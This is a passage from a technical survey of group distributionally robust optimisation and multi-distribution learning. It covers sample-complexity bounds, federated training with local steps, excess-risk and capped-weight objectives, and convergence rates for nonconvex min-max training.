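They also prove that any r-round algorithm needs at least order d m^(1/r) examples on some problems. This bound lacks the factor of 1/ε. The table shows the factor by which the number of domains multiplies d in each bound when m = 256.

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |

A one-round learner also has a multiplier of 256, so the algorithm gains nothing from a second round. A more elaborate form of boosting achieves a multiplier of 16 with three rounds.

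The lower bound for two rounds comes from domains whose difficulty is hidden from the learner. Suppose d = 3,000 and there are 100 domains. One takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each, and the other 89 take 10 each. Examples from one domain give no information about the labels in another. The learner can't distinguish a hard domain from an easier one until it has drawn about as many examples as the easier one requires.

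With three rounds, the learner can draw 10 examples from every domain, then 100 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, then 1,000 from the last one. The total is 3,100. With two rounds, it has to skip a step:

- It can draw 10 examples from every domain and then 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, for a total of 12,000.
- It can draw 100 examples from every domain and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000.

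In general, three rounds cost order d on this problem and two cost order d√m.

When no classifier in the class is perfect, Haghtalab and colleagues reach the optimal (d + m)/ε² examples in about √m rounds. Earlier methods with the same sample count needed on the order of (log m)/ε² rounds, which is far more when ε is small. It is unknown whether √m rounds are necessary. Haghtalab and colleagues also analyse an abstract version of the problem, in which the learner can evaluate only mixtures close to those it has sampled enough, and must extend the set of mixtures it can evaluate one round at a time. Any method that works this way needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of m, so a method that needs far fewer rounds would have to work differently.

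### When noisy labels remove the advantage

With a single domain, moderate label noise does not rule out the fast 1/ε rate. Suppose the class contains the best possible classifier, and each label is wrong with a probability of at most η, where η is a constant below ½. Learning then takes order d/ε examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether m domains that share the same best classifier could be learned from (d + m)/ε examples. They proved that even with a constant noise rate of ¼, the learner needs at least order

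d/ε + m × min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term is the number of examples needed to test whether a classifier is good enough on each domain. Without noise, about 1/ε examples are enough to catch an error rate of ε. With noise, the learner has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes about 1/ε² examples. Alternatively, the learner can find the best classifier for that domain using its data alone and compare the two classifiers, which takes d/ε examples. In the proof, a given classifier is good enough on m − 1 domains but not on one other, and the learner has to test them all because it doesn't know which one that is.

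For d = 100, m = 50 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 22,000 examples, compared with the hoped-for 3,000. Learning each domain separately would take 100,000. At ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 million, the same as for separate learning, so sharing data between domains no longer helps.

The lower bound applies even if the learner may return a different classifier for each domain, which is easier than finding one for all of them. Hanashiro and colleagues also consider a stricter goal, where the learner must come within ε of each domain's lowest error rate without knowing that rate. This adds m√d/ε to the lower bound, or 10,000 examples here.

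### Local steps in federated training

In federated training, each client device or group of devices is a domain, and a central server holds the shared model and the mixture weights. Updating the mixture after every gradient step would require sending the model between the server and the devices at every step.

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, reduce the number of exchanges by letting clients take τ steps on their own. One communication round of their method, called DRFA, works as follows:

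1. The server draws a few clients with probabilities given by q and sends them the model, along with a random step number between 1 and τ.
2. Each client takes τ gradient steps on its own data. It returns its final parameters and a snapshot of its parameters at the random step.
3. The server averages the final parameters to get the next model, and averages the snapshots separately.
4. The server sends the average snapshot to a new set of clients, drawn uniformly, and they report their losses on it.
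5. The server multiplies these losses by τ and uses them to update q.

The snapshot estimates how far q would have moved if the server had updated it at every step. Suppose a client's loss over four steps is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Updating at every step would use all four losses, which add up to 2.0. Four times the loss at a random step is also 2.0 on average, while four times the final loss is only 0.8. The estimate is noisy, with a variance of order τ².

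For convex losses, the error after T steps is of order T^(−3/8) with T^(3/4) communication rounds, and of order T^(−1/2) with communication at every step. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression*, note that both methods need on the order of 1/ε² rounds to reach an error of ε. So in theory, taking local steps between rounds adds computation without saving communication.

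Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, use the same snapshot scheme for a harder objective, in which the adversary chooses the mixture and can also alter each client's data, with a penalty for larger changes. Letting the adversary alter the data is meant to protect against small, unrepresentative client datasets. Their error is also of order T^(−3/8), but with T^(1/8) local steps per round and an added term for solving the adversary's data problem only approximately. The table shows the number of steps and rounds needed for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and the approximation term.

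| Method | Gradient steps | Communication rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Communication at every step | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deng and colleagues | 215,000 | 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 215,000 | 46,000 |

Liu and colleagues state the trade-off more generally. With T^b local steps per round, their analysis gives an error of order T^(−(1/2 − b)). Reaching an error of ε then takes on the order of ε^(−2(1−b)/(1−2b)) rounds. This number is smallest at b = 0, when there are no extra local steps. Both theorems average over training runs before taking the worst mixture, so they don't bound the worst-domain risk of the model from any particular run.

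In experiments, local steps reduced communication. Deng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with ten devices that each held one class. They tried 5, 10 and 15 local steps between communication rounds. With more local steps, accuracy on the worst device reached 50% in fewer rounds, but after more gradient steps. Ordinary federated averaging had not reached 50% after 300 rounds. Bai and colleagues also found that DRFA with three local steps needed fewer rounds than communicating at every step.

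Their own method takes one step per round and updates the mixture with Hedge. It resets the weights to equal about every √T rounds so that no domain starts a new block with almost no weight. For non-convex losses, their bound on the number of rounds grows with (log m)², while earlier bounds grew with m² or faster. On handwriting data, the method performed about as well as DRFA when there were 20 or 50 writers, and needed fewer rounds than DRFA when there were 100, 500 or 1,000.

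In *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) use only one download and one upload per round. Each client uploads its updated parameters and its loss on the model it received, and the server then takes a Hedge step. A single phone has too little data to be a domain, so the domains are regions or types of text. The method has no convergence guarantee, but they tested it on language models for the Spanish keyboards of millions of devices. Compared with ordinary federated averaging, perplexity on Argentine Spanish, the hardest domain, fell from 56.0 to 53.4, but it rose from 50.5 to 60.6 on Latin American Spanish and from 44.2 to 52.2 on US Spanish. The highest of the three perplexities thus rose from 56.0 to 60.6, although the method is designed to reduce the worst domain's loss.

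## Which loss should the adversary compare across domains?

Comparing raw losses works badly when one domain is much noisier than the others. Suppose a model predicts a single number w, and the loss is squared error. In domain A the correct answer is always 0. In domain B it is −1 or 3 with equal probability, and nothing in the input indicates which. B's answers have mean 1 and variance 4, so the risk is w² on A and (w−1)² + 4 on B. This is the earlier quadratic example with 4 added to B's risk, and no choice of w can remove that 4.

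B has the higher risk for every w below 2.5, so the adversary puts all its weight on B, and the robust choice is w = 1. Compared with w = 0.5, this lowers B's risk from 4.25 to 4 but raises A's from 0.25 to 1. Smaller amounts of noise also shift the result. If the noise has variance v, the robust choice is w = (1+v)/2 for v up to 1, and w = 1 for larger v.

Some remedies subtract a reference loss from each domain's loss before the adversary compares them. Others keep the raw losses but limit the weight any one domain can get.

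### Subtracting the best achievable loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed minimising the worst excess risk. Write R_i* for the lowest risk that any permitted model achieves on domain i. The objective is

min over w, max over q in the simplex, of q_1 (R_1(w) − R_1*) + … + q_m (R_m(w) − R_m*)

In the example, R* is 0 for A and 4 for B. The excess risks are w² and (w−1)², so the best choice is again w = 0.5, however noisy B is.

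With n training examples, the worst excess risk provably comes within order 1/√n of the lowest achievable value. For squared loss and a convex class of predictors, this gap shrinks as 1/n if one predictor is nearly the best on every domain. Under the same conditions, the worst raw risk converges no faster than 1/√n for some problems. The noise in B's answers makes its measured risk fluctuate, but much of that fluctuation cancels when we subtract one model's loss from another's on the same examples.

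Their algorithm solves a complete training problem in every round, which is slow on large datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace it with stochastic updates in three stages:

1. Train a separate model on each domain for T steps, with one new example per step.
2. Estimate each model's risk using T more examples from its domain.
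3. Run the usual min-max procedure for T rounds, subtracting these estimates from the domains' losses.

This procedure uses 3mT examples and reaches an error of order √((log m)/T), the same order as group DRO with one example from every domain per round. The second stage is optional because the third can instead subtract the separate model's loss on each example it uses.

An anytime version trains all m separate models alongside the main one, but its error has extra logarithmic factors. On synthetic data, it reached a worst excess risk of 0.05 in 255 seconds, while Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm took 1,471 seconds. The main drawback of the anytime version is that it must store and update m extra models.

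Excess risk also helps when domains have different amounts of data. Weighted group DRO, described earlier, gives small domains a looser target unless one model has almost no risk on any domain. With excess risk, it is enough that one model is the best on every domain, even if some domains are noisy. The excess risk on domain i is then of order 1/n_m + 1/√n_i, ignoring logarithms, where n_i is the number of examples in domain i and n_m is the number in the smallest domain.

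### Errors in the reference loss

In practice, R_i* is only an estimate. Let e_i be the amount by which the estimate for domain i is too high. The true objective is then the estimated one plus q_1 e_1 + … + q_m e_m. This sum lies between the smallest and the largest e_i for every mixture, so

true duality gap ≤ estimated duality gap + largest e_i − smallest e_i

Zhang and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, in which the extra term is twice the largest error. If every estimate is wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel. After T steps of separate training, the errors are of order √((log m)/T), so they don't change the convergence rate.

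Suppose the estimate for B in the example is 4.1 instead of 4. B's excess risk then looks 0.1 lower than it is, and the procedure returns w = 0.45. The true excess risk on B is 0.3025. This exceeds the best achievable worst case by 0.0525, which is within the bound of 0.1.

The loss of a poorly trained separate model overestimates R_i*. This is most likely in small domains, which the adversary may therefore neglect. Measuring a separate model's loss on its own training examples can instead underestimate R_i*, because an overfitted model has an unusually low loss on those examples.

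### Results on domains with unequal noise

Zhang and colleagues compared group DRO with the excess-risk method on six synthetic classification domains. The domains had similar correct classifiers, but the share of flipped labels rose from 5% in the first to 30% in the sixth. Group DRO had lower risk on the two noisiest domains, and the excess-risk method had lower risk on the other four. On the Adult income data, with six groups defined by race and gender, group DRO did slightly better on the three groups with high risk.

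Group DRO's losses also fell faster in wall-clock time because it had no separate models to train. The experiment confirms that the objectives favour different domains, but it doesn't show which result is better.

### Choosing the reference loss

Excess risk is one case of a more general objective. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) subtract a calibration constant r_i from each domain's risk and minimise the largest R_i(w) − r_i. Setting every r_i to zero gives group DRO, and setting r_i = R_i* gives excess risk. They also mention Meinshausen and Bühlmann's earlier proposal to subtract the variance of the correct answers, which needs no extra models but subtracts too much from domains where the answers vary a lot and are easy to predict.

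The constants r_i can also be limits on acceptable loss. If the largest R_i(w) − r_i is negative, the model meets the limit on every domain. A later section discusses another choice of constants, the adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues make for small groups.

Choosing constants is related to choosing mixture weights. If w_0 minimises the average risk under some fixed weights, then it also minimises the calibrated objective with r_i = R_i(w_0). This is because every difference R_i(w) − r_i is zero at w_0, while at any other w the weighted average of the differences is at least zero, so the largest difference must be at least zero. For example, ERM on 90% A and 10% B gives w = 0.1, and with the constants 0.01 and 4.81 this is also the robust solution. A calibrated objective can therefore justify any fixed mixture of the data, so its usefulness depends on the reasons for choosing the constants.

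When there are too many domains to train a separate model for each, Zhang and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation. It subtracts a single reference model's risk on each domain, as does DoReMi, a method for choosing language-model training data. They propose using the model with the lowest average risk across the domains as the reference. But if this model comes from the same class as the model being trained and fully minimises the average, it already solves the new min-max problem, so robust training can't improve on it. The reference has to be weaker, less fully trained or different in some other way.

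The case for comparing raw loss is that people experience the model's actual errors. Suppose a medical classifier has an error rate of 30% on one group of patients, where the best possible rate is 29%. On another group its error rate is 3%, and the best possible rate is zero. The excess errors are 1 and 3 percentage points, so an adversary that compares excess error focuses on the second group. This may be the wrong priority if the aim is fairness. The 29% may also reflect missing measurements or an unsuitable type of model, and subtracting it hides these problems.

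Raw loss can also give a better compromise when no model is good everywhere. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors:

| Predictor | Risk on domain 1 | Risk on domain 2 | Worst risk | Worst excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising excess risk selects the second predictor, which is better by 0.01 on domain 1 and worse by 0.5 on domain 2. Group DRO selects the third, which they call arguably the right choice.

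But training on raw loss can't make a model do better on a domain than the best model for that domain. In the medical case, group DRO could reduce the first group's error by at most one percentage point, and might raise the second group's error by much more. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend finding the best achievable loss for each group before using any robust method. Data from other groups can help estimate this loss when a group has few examples. If the loss is unacceptable, the remedy is a better model or better data, for example from replacing the bad cameras that produced one group's images.

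Raw loss is a reasonable choice when absolute performance matters and most of the difference in loss between domains is reducible. If most of that difference is irreducible, comparing raw losses mainly worsens performance on the domains with lower loss.

### Limiting the weight on one domain

Capping each weight at 1/k makes the objective the average of the k worst risks. This reduces the influence of an outlier domain without estimating R_i*. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with 16 domains whose answers are 0 or 1. The share of ones is 50% in the first domain and ranges from 86% to 100% in the others. Under squared error, group DRO predicts 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.25 on every domain. Minimising the average of the five worst risks instead gives a prediction of 0.8, which raises the first domain's risk to 0.34 but lowers the average risk of the other 15 to 0.082.

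Their algorithm applies the Hedge update and then moves to the mixture within the cap that is nearest in relative entropy. This takes on the order of m + k log k operations. With one example from every domain per round, the earlier convergence bound holds with ln(m/k) in place of ln m. A version that samples only k domains per round needs on the order of m(log m)/ε² examples in total, the same order as group DRO.

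The bound now applies to the average loss over the k worst domains, which is a weaker guarantee. If losses are non-negative and this average is 0.1 with k = 5, one domain could still have a loss of 0.5. The cap also works poorly if there are k or more noisy domains, since they can receive all the weight.

Ranked weights allow a more gradual compromise. Soma and colleagues fix weights α_1 ≥ α_2 ≥ … ≥ α_m that sum to one, then give α_1 to the domain with the highest risk, α_2 to the next, and so on. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, risks of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 give an objective of 0.61. The adversary can choose any reordering of the weights or any average of reorderings. Finding the nearest permitted mixture takes O(m log m) operations. If each round samples every domain, the same convergence proof applies, with ln m replaced by ln m − H(α), where H(α) = −Σ α_i ln α_i is the entropy of the weights.

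A fourth option is to let q range over the whole simplex but penalise its distance from a prior mixture p, such as the expected proportions after deployment. The adversary maximises

Σ q_i R_i(w) − τ Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. As in the derivation of Hedge, the solution is q_i proportional to p_i exp(R_i(w)/τ). A large τ gives nearly the average risk under p, and a small τ gives nearly the worst risk. Substituting the solution turns the objective into

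V(w) = τ ln(p_1 exp(R_1(w)/τ) + … + p_m exp(R_m(w)/τ))

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so every R_i(w) is at most V(w) + τ ln(1/p_i). With ten domains, an equal prior and τ = 0.1, no domain's risk exceeds V by more than 0.23. The extra computation is negligible, since the new weights are proportional to

(q_i p_i^(η_q τ) exp(η_q ℓ_i))^(1/(1 + η_q τ))

This pulls the mixture back towards the prior in every round and, like the regularisation described earlier, helps damp the cycles.

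The table compares the options on the noisy two-domain example.

| Objective | Adversary maximises | Permitted mixtures | Main extra cost | Resulting w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst risk | Σ q_i R_i | Whole simplex | None | 1 |
| Excess risk | Σ q_i (R_i − R_i*) | Whole simplex | One model per domain | 0.5 |
| Calibrated risk | Σ q_i (R_i − r_i) | Whole simplex | Choosing the constants | 0 to 1, depending on r_i |
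| Average of k worst | Σ q_i R_i | No weight above 1/k | Enforcing the cap | 0.5 for k = 2 |
| Ranked weights | Σ q_i R_i | Reorderings of α and their averages | Sorting and projection | 0.7 for weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Penalty towards a prior | Σ q_i R_i − τ Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i) | Whole simplex | Choosing p and τ | 0.71 for equal p and τ = 4 |

Only methods that subtract a reference can fully separate noise from error that training could remove. The average of the worst k domains gives 0.5 at k = 2 only because there are two domains in total, which makes it the ordinary average.

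### Uncertainty within a domain

All these objectives rely on the training examples representing each domain well. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces R_i(w) with the worst risk over distributions close to domain i's data. Closeness is measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary can therefore change the examples as well as the mixture.

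For neural networks they use a penalty instead of a fixed limit on the distance. Each example z then contributes the maximum, over altered examples z′, of

ℓ(w; z′) − γ c(z, z′)

where c is the cost of changing z into z′ and γ is the strength of the penalty. Each round searches for a damaging change to every example by gradient ascent, updates q from the resulting losses, and then updates the model. The search took 100 gradient steps per example in their experiments, so the method is far more expensive than group DRO.

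They tested it on the Adult data, with six groups defined by race and whether income exceeded $50,000. Education levels were equally common in the training data but had their natural frequencies in the test data. Over ten runs, average worst-group accuracy was 8.2% for ERM, 56.1% for group DRO and 61.3% for their method. The standard deviations were 3.9 percentage points for group DRO and 6.1 for their method, so the improvement is uncertain. When they varied the proportion of people with higher education from 10% to 90%, worst-group accuracy stayed at about 60% to 63% for their method, compared with 40% to 45% for group DRO.

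The best γ was 0.0001, the smallest value tried. A penalty this weak hardly restricts the changes, so the number and size of the gradient steps probably mattered more.

### How the domains are drawn

The risk of a merged domain is a weighted average of the original domains' risks, so merging can lower the worst risk at a given w but never raise it, and splitting a domain has the opposite effect. The same is true of excess risk, but merging can also hide a conflict between domains. For example, merging equal shares of domains with risks w² and (w−1)² gives a risk of (w−0.5)² + 0.25. The excess-risk objective subtracts the 0.25 as if it were noise, although it comes from the disagreement between the two domains.

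Splitting can also have the opposite effect. Suppose we split the noisy domain B by its answers, so that one part always has the answer −1 and the other always has 3. Their risks are (w+1)² and (w−3)², each with a minimum of zero. Minimising the worst excess risk now gives w = 1, the same as group DRO on the original domains, because the noise has become a difference between domains. Defining groups partly by the correct label, as is common in classification, can cause this problem.

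Splitting a domain into identical parts changes some objectives. If three domains have risks of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average of the two highest risks is 0.5. Splitting the first domain into two identical ones raises that average to 0.6. The worst risk stays the same, and so does the objective with a prior if the two parts split the original domain's prior weight between them.

The choice of groups also determines which failures are visible. Konti and colleagues count 3,980 Black people with incomes of at most $50,000 in the Adult data and 555 with higher incomes. A model that always predicts the lower income is 88% accurate for Black people as a whole but wrong about all 555 with higher incomes.

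Automatic grouping doesn't avoid the choice. Soma and colleagues note that one method, which forms groups from a model's mistakes, often produces many groups, and a few outlier groups could dominate the objective. Słowik and Bottou recommend deploying a model on a trial basis and checking its worst errors for groups that the designers missed. They recommend adding any such group to the list and repeating the whole process, including estimating the new group's best achievable loss.

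## What can be proved for neural networks?

The theorems guarantee much less for neural networks in general than for convex risks. They show that training passes close to points where no small change in the parameters would noticeably lower the worst-domain loss, but they don't limit how high that loss is. Stronger guarantees are possible if ordinary training works well on every fixed mixture, or if the network is a single neuron.

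### Where the convex proof fails

The convex proof first requires the loss at the averaged parameters to be no higher than the average loss of the parameters visited. This can fail badly even in a tiny network. ReLU units turn negative numbers into zero and leave other numbers unchanged. A network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units always outputs x if the units have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. Swapping the two units changes the list of parameters but not the output. Averaging the two lists makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

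The proof also assumes that the loss is convex. It bounds the regret of gradient descent using the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents. Without convexity, the gradient can be zero even when other parameters would give a much lower loss.

The adversary's half of the proof survives. The objective is linear in q for any type of model, so Hedge keeps its regret bound.

### A robust model that no fixed mixture selects

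Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the robust model minimises the expected loss under some fixed mixture. They also give a non-convex counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The robust parameter value has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Minimising the loss under any fixed weighting of the two points gives one of two other values, each with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

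Simple formulas produce the same effect. Let w lie between 0 and 1, with risk 2w − w² on domain A and 1 − w² on domain B. The worst risk is lowest at w = 0.5, where both risks are 0.75. With weight s on A, the expected loss is

s(2w − w²) + (1 − s)(1 − w²) = 1 − s + 2sw − w²

This curves downwards, so its minimum is always at w = 0 or w = 1, where one of the domains has a risk of 1. With equal weights, w = 0.5 is a stationary point (the slope there is zero), but it is the worst choice of w for that mixture.

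This problem has no saddle point. The lowest loss at any fixed mixture is at most 0.5, while the worst risk is at least 0.75 for every w. The duality gap therefore never falls below 0.25, even at the robust optimum. For a real network we could not compute the gap, because we would need to know the lowest loss that any parameters achieve on the mixture.

### Near-stationary points and the Moreau envelope

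Let Φ(w) be the largest R_i(w). Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) note in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that finding the global minimum of such a function is NP-hard in general. The usual substitute is an ε-stationary point, where the gradient has length at most ε.

That definition is too strict for a maximum of several risks, which has kinks. The function |w| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so for any ε below 1, only the exact minimum would count as ε-stationary. The Moreau envelope avoids this by smoothing the function. Suppose each risk is ℓ-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. Then Φ is weakly convex, because adding (ℓ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex. The envelope is

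Φ_env(w) = min over v of Φ(v) + ℓ‖v − w‖²

The minimising v is unique, and the envelope's gradient is 2ℓ(w − v). If this gradient has length at most ε, then v is within ε/(2ℓ) of w, and Φ has a subgradient of length at most ε at v. At a kink in Φ, the subgradients include all the slopes between those on the two sides.

In the two-domain example ℓ = 2, and adding w² turns the worst risk into the larger of 1 and 2w, which is convex. The point w = 0.52 is very close to a stationary point, yet the slope of Φ there is 0.96. The envelope's gradient reflects this closeness better. The minimising v is 0.5, so the gradient is only 4 × 0.02 = 0.08.

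Lin and colleagues also state in a lemma that the envelope is strongly convex, and Konti and colleagues repeat the claim. This can't be true in general, because a strongly convex function has only one stationary point and the envelope in the example has three, at w = 0, 0.5 and 1. The convergence rates don't depend on this property.

### A slow model and a fast adversary

If the adversary in the example keeps equal weights, gradient descent moves w away from 0.5 to an endpoint, where the worst risk is 1. If the adversary puts all the weight on the worst domain in every round, w moves towards 0.5 from either side. Starting from w = 0.1 with η_w = 0.02, w reaches 0.5 after about 41 rounds and then stays within 0.02 of it.

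Lin and colleagues therefore use a much smaller step size for the model than for the adversary. Write Δ_t for the adversary's shortfall in round t, which is Φ(w_t) − F(w_t, q_t). Let G again be the maximum length of the gradients. Ignoring constants, their argument for exact gradients is as follows:

1. Each model step lowers the envelope by about η_w times its squared gradient, apart from errors of order η_w ℓΔ_t and η_w² ℓG². Averaged over T rounds, the squared gradient is therefore at most of order 1/(η_w T) + ℓ × (average Δ_t) + η_w ℓG².
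2. The best mixture can change completely after a tiny change in w. In the example, it moves from all B at w = 0.49 to all A at w = 0.51. The proof therefore splits the run into blocks of b rounds and compares the adversary with the mixture that was best at the start of each block.
3. Within a block, the adversary's regret adds 1/(η_q b) to the average shortfall, and the model's movement adds η_w G² b. With the best choice of b, the total is of order G√(η_w/η_q).
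4. To bring the squared gradient down to ε², the ratio η_q/η_w must be of order 1/ε⁴. With a constant η_q, the model's step is of order ε⁴, and the 1/(η_w T) term then requires order 1/ε⁶ rounds.

With noisy gradients, η_q must also shrink as ε² to limit the noise in the mixture. This makes η_w of order ε⁶ and the number of rounds of order 1/ε⁸. Halving ε therefore takes 256 times as many rounds, while halving the duality gap in the convex case takes 4 times as many.

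The theorem applies to a w drawn at random from the whole run. The last w may be much worse, and q can keep changing a lot even when w is nearly stationary, so the theorem is consistent with the cycles described earlier. Lin and colleagues note that in practice people usually stop when the learning curve flattens, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The earlier proof covers an adversary that takes ordinary gradient steps. Konti and colleagues adapt it to Hedge for their method, which also alters the training examples. They also prove a bound of order 1/ε⁶ iterations, each using gradients over the whole dataset. However, their theorem requires the penalty on altering examples to exceed a bound on how fast the loss's gradient changes as an example changes. The very weak penalty that worked best in their experiments is probably far too small to meet this condition.

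The proof also assumes that no mixture weight falls below a fixed floor, but Hedge doesn't ensure this. If one domain's loss stays 0.5 below another's for 100 rounds with η_q = 1, the ratio of their weights falls by a factor of e^50. Mixing a small share of equal weights into q would enforce a floor, but the theorem covers the algorithm without this change.

### Faster methods

*A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty (p/2)‖w − z‖² to the model's objective, where z is a slowly moving average of the parameters w. Each round updates w, then q, and then moves z a small fraction of the way towards w. The penalty is strong enough to make the objective convex in w when z is fixed. In the example, the curvature in w is −2, and p = 10 raises it to 8.

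With exact gradients, this method takes order 1/ε⁴ rounds in general. For the maximum of a finite number of risks, as in group DRO, it takes only order 1/ε² if every domain with zero weight at a stationary pair (w, q) has a risk strictly below the highest. At such a pair, every domain with positive weight has the highest risk, and the weighted gradients cancel. The theorem requires z to move slowly enough, but doesn't specify how slowly.

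These rates are for making w and q nearly stationary together, which is a weaker goal. Under a conversion that Lin and colleagues prove, making w an ε-stationary point of the worst-domain loss requires the pair to be stationary to within ε². The 1/ε⁴ rate then becomes 1/ε⁸, which is worse than Lin and colleagues' 1/ε⁶, while the 1/ε² rate becomes 1/ε⁴, which is better.

Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, use the adversary's linearity to prove a faster rate. They train models under limits on how often different groups receive each prediction. Each limit has a multiplier that enters the objective linearly, as q does in group DRO. Descent ascent then reaches stationarity at a rate of T^(−1/4), which corresponds to order 1/ε⁴ rounds, compared with Lin and colleagues' rate of T^(−1/6) for exact gradients.

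Finding the exact worst domain in every round also helps. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies a 2019 theorem by Davis and Drusvyatskiy, which shows that order 1/ε⁴ noisy model updates suffice when the adversary's problem is solved exactly. In group DRO, this would mean measuring every domain's risk exactly before each update, which takes a full pass over a stored dataset and is impossible with fresh samples.

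### Conditions on the adversary's objective

Many faster rates assume a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the objective is far from its best value. For an adversary that can choose any q, it is

½‖∇_q F(w, q)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(w) − F(w, q))

for some fixed μ > 0. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, shows how well plain descent ascent can do under this condition. Write κ for ℓ/μ and σ² for the variance of the gradients. With a fixed ratio of step sizes that never increase, the number of rounds is of order κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴, and no choice of step sizes improves this. A smoothed method needs only about κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴.

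Ha also proves that the adversary's steps must be larger than the model's by a factor of order κ². With a smaller ratio, the model can circle forever at a distance from the minimum, even when the gradients are exact and the worst-case loss is a quadratic bowl.

These results don't apply directly to group DRO. If q were unrestricted, a linear objective would have no maximum unless every risk was zero. Restricting q to the simplex fixes this, but the natural version of the inequality then fails when risks are nearly equal, and robust training tends to make the highest risks equal. Suppose there are two domains, A's risk is higher than B's by d, and the adversary puts weight t on B. The objective is then td below its maximum over q, while half the squared gradient along the simplex is d²/4. The inequality therefore requires d ≥ 4μt, which fails for any fixed positive μ and t when d is small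 enough.

Subtracting (τ/2)‖q − p‖² from the objective, where p is a prior mixture, makes it strongly concave in q. Another of Lin and colleagues' theorems then applies, although Ha's still doesn't, because the adversary is confined to the simplex. Lin and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of order κ²/ε² evaluations with exact gradients and κ³/ε⁴ with noisy ones, where κ is now ℓ/τ. To keep the penalty from moving the stationary points too far, τ has to be of order ε². The bounds then become 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε¹⁰, so the penalty doesn't improve the rate for the original problem. It does help if we want to solve the penalised problem itself, since τ then stays fixed.

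*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) uses a weaker condition that group DRO meets without a penalty. The condition is only that the gradient's length, after allowing for the edges of the permitted set, is at least μ times the shortfall. In the two-domain case, the inequality d/√2 ≥ μtd holds with μ = 1/√2, however close the risks are. The paper's method combines smoothing with variance reduction and needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ fresh examples, or √N/ε⁴ gradient evaluations on N stored examples.

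The table compares the methods that apply to group DRO without a penalty. The last column uses Lin and colleagues' conversion where necessary.

| Method | Gradients | Cost for a stationary pair | Cost for a stationary worst-domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model, fast adversary | Exact | – | 1/ε⁶ |
| Slow model, fast adversary | Noisy | – | 1/ε⁸ |
| Exact worst domain in every round | Noisy for the model | – | 1/ε⁴ |
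| Smoothed | Exact | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁸ |
| Smoothed, no zero-weight domain tied for worst | Exact | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Smoothed with variance reduction | Noisy | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε¹² |

All of these results assume smooth risks, or at least weakly convex ones. Networks with ReLU units generally have neither property.

### How bad a stationary point can be

In the two-domain example, w = 0 is exactly stationary, although its worst risk of 1 is the highest possible. Gradient noise would soon move w away from this point because the worst risk falls as w increases. A poor local minimum is also stationary, and noise may not be enough to move w out of it. None of the rates above distinguishes these points from the robust optimum.

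A guarantee about the loss needs a further assumption. If Φ satisfies a PL inequality with constant μ, an ε-stationary point where Φ is differentiable has a loss within ε²/(2μ) of the lowest achievable value. For ε = μ = 0.1, that is 0.05. *Fast Objective & Duality Gap Convergence for Non-Convex Strongly-Concave Min-Max Problems* (2020) assumes a PL condition and a strongly concave objective for the adversary, and proves that both the loss and the duality gap converge to their best values. In the example, Φ violates the PL inequality at w = 0, where the slope is zero but the loss is not the lowest.

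The training losses can be more informative than these theorems. If losses can't be negative and the worst domain's training loss is 0.02, no other model can lower the worst-case loss by more than 0.02. But if it is 0.7, we can't tell from stationarity whether the lowest achievable value is 0.69 or 0.

### A random choice among trained models

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, avoid the problem by assuming that ordinary training works. They assume an oracle, a training procedure that takes any fixed mixture and returns a model whose loss is at most α times the lowest achievable on that mixture. In each round, the adversary updates q with Hedge, and the oracle trains a new model on q. After T rounds, the method returns one of the T models, chosen at random.

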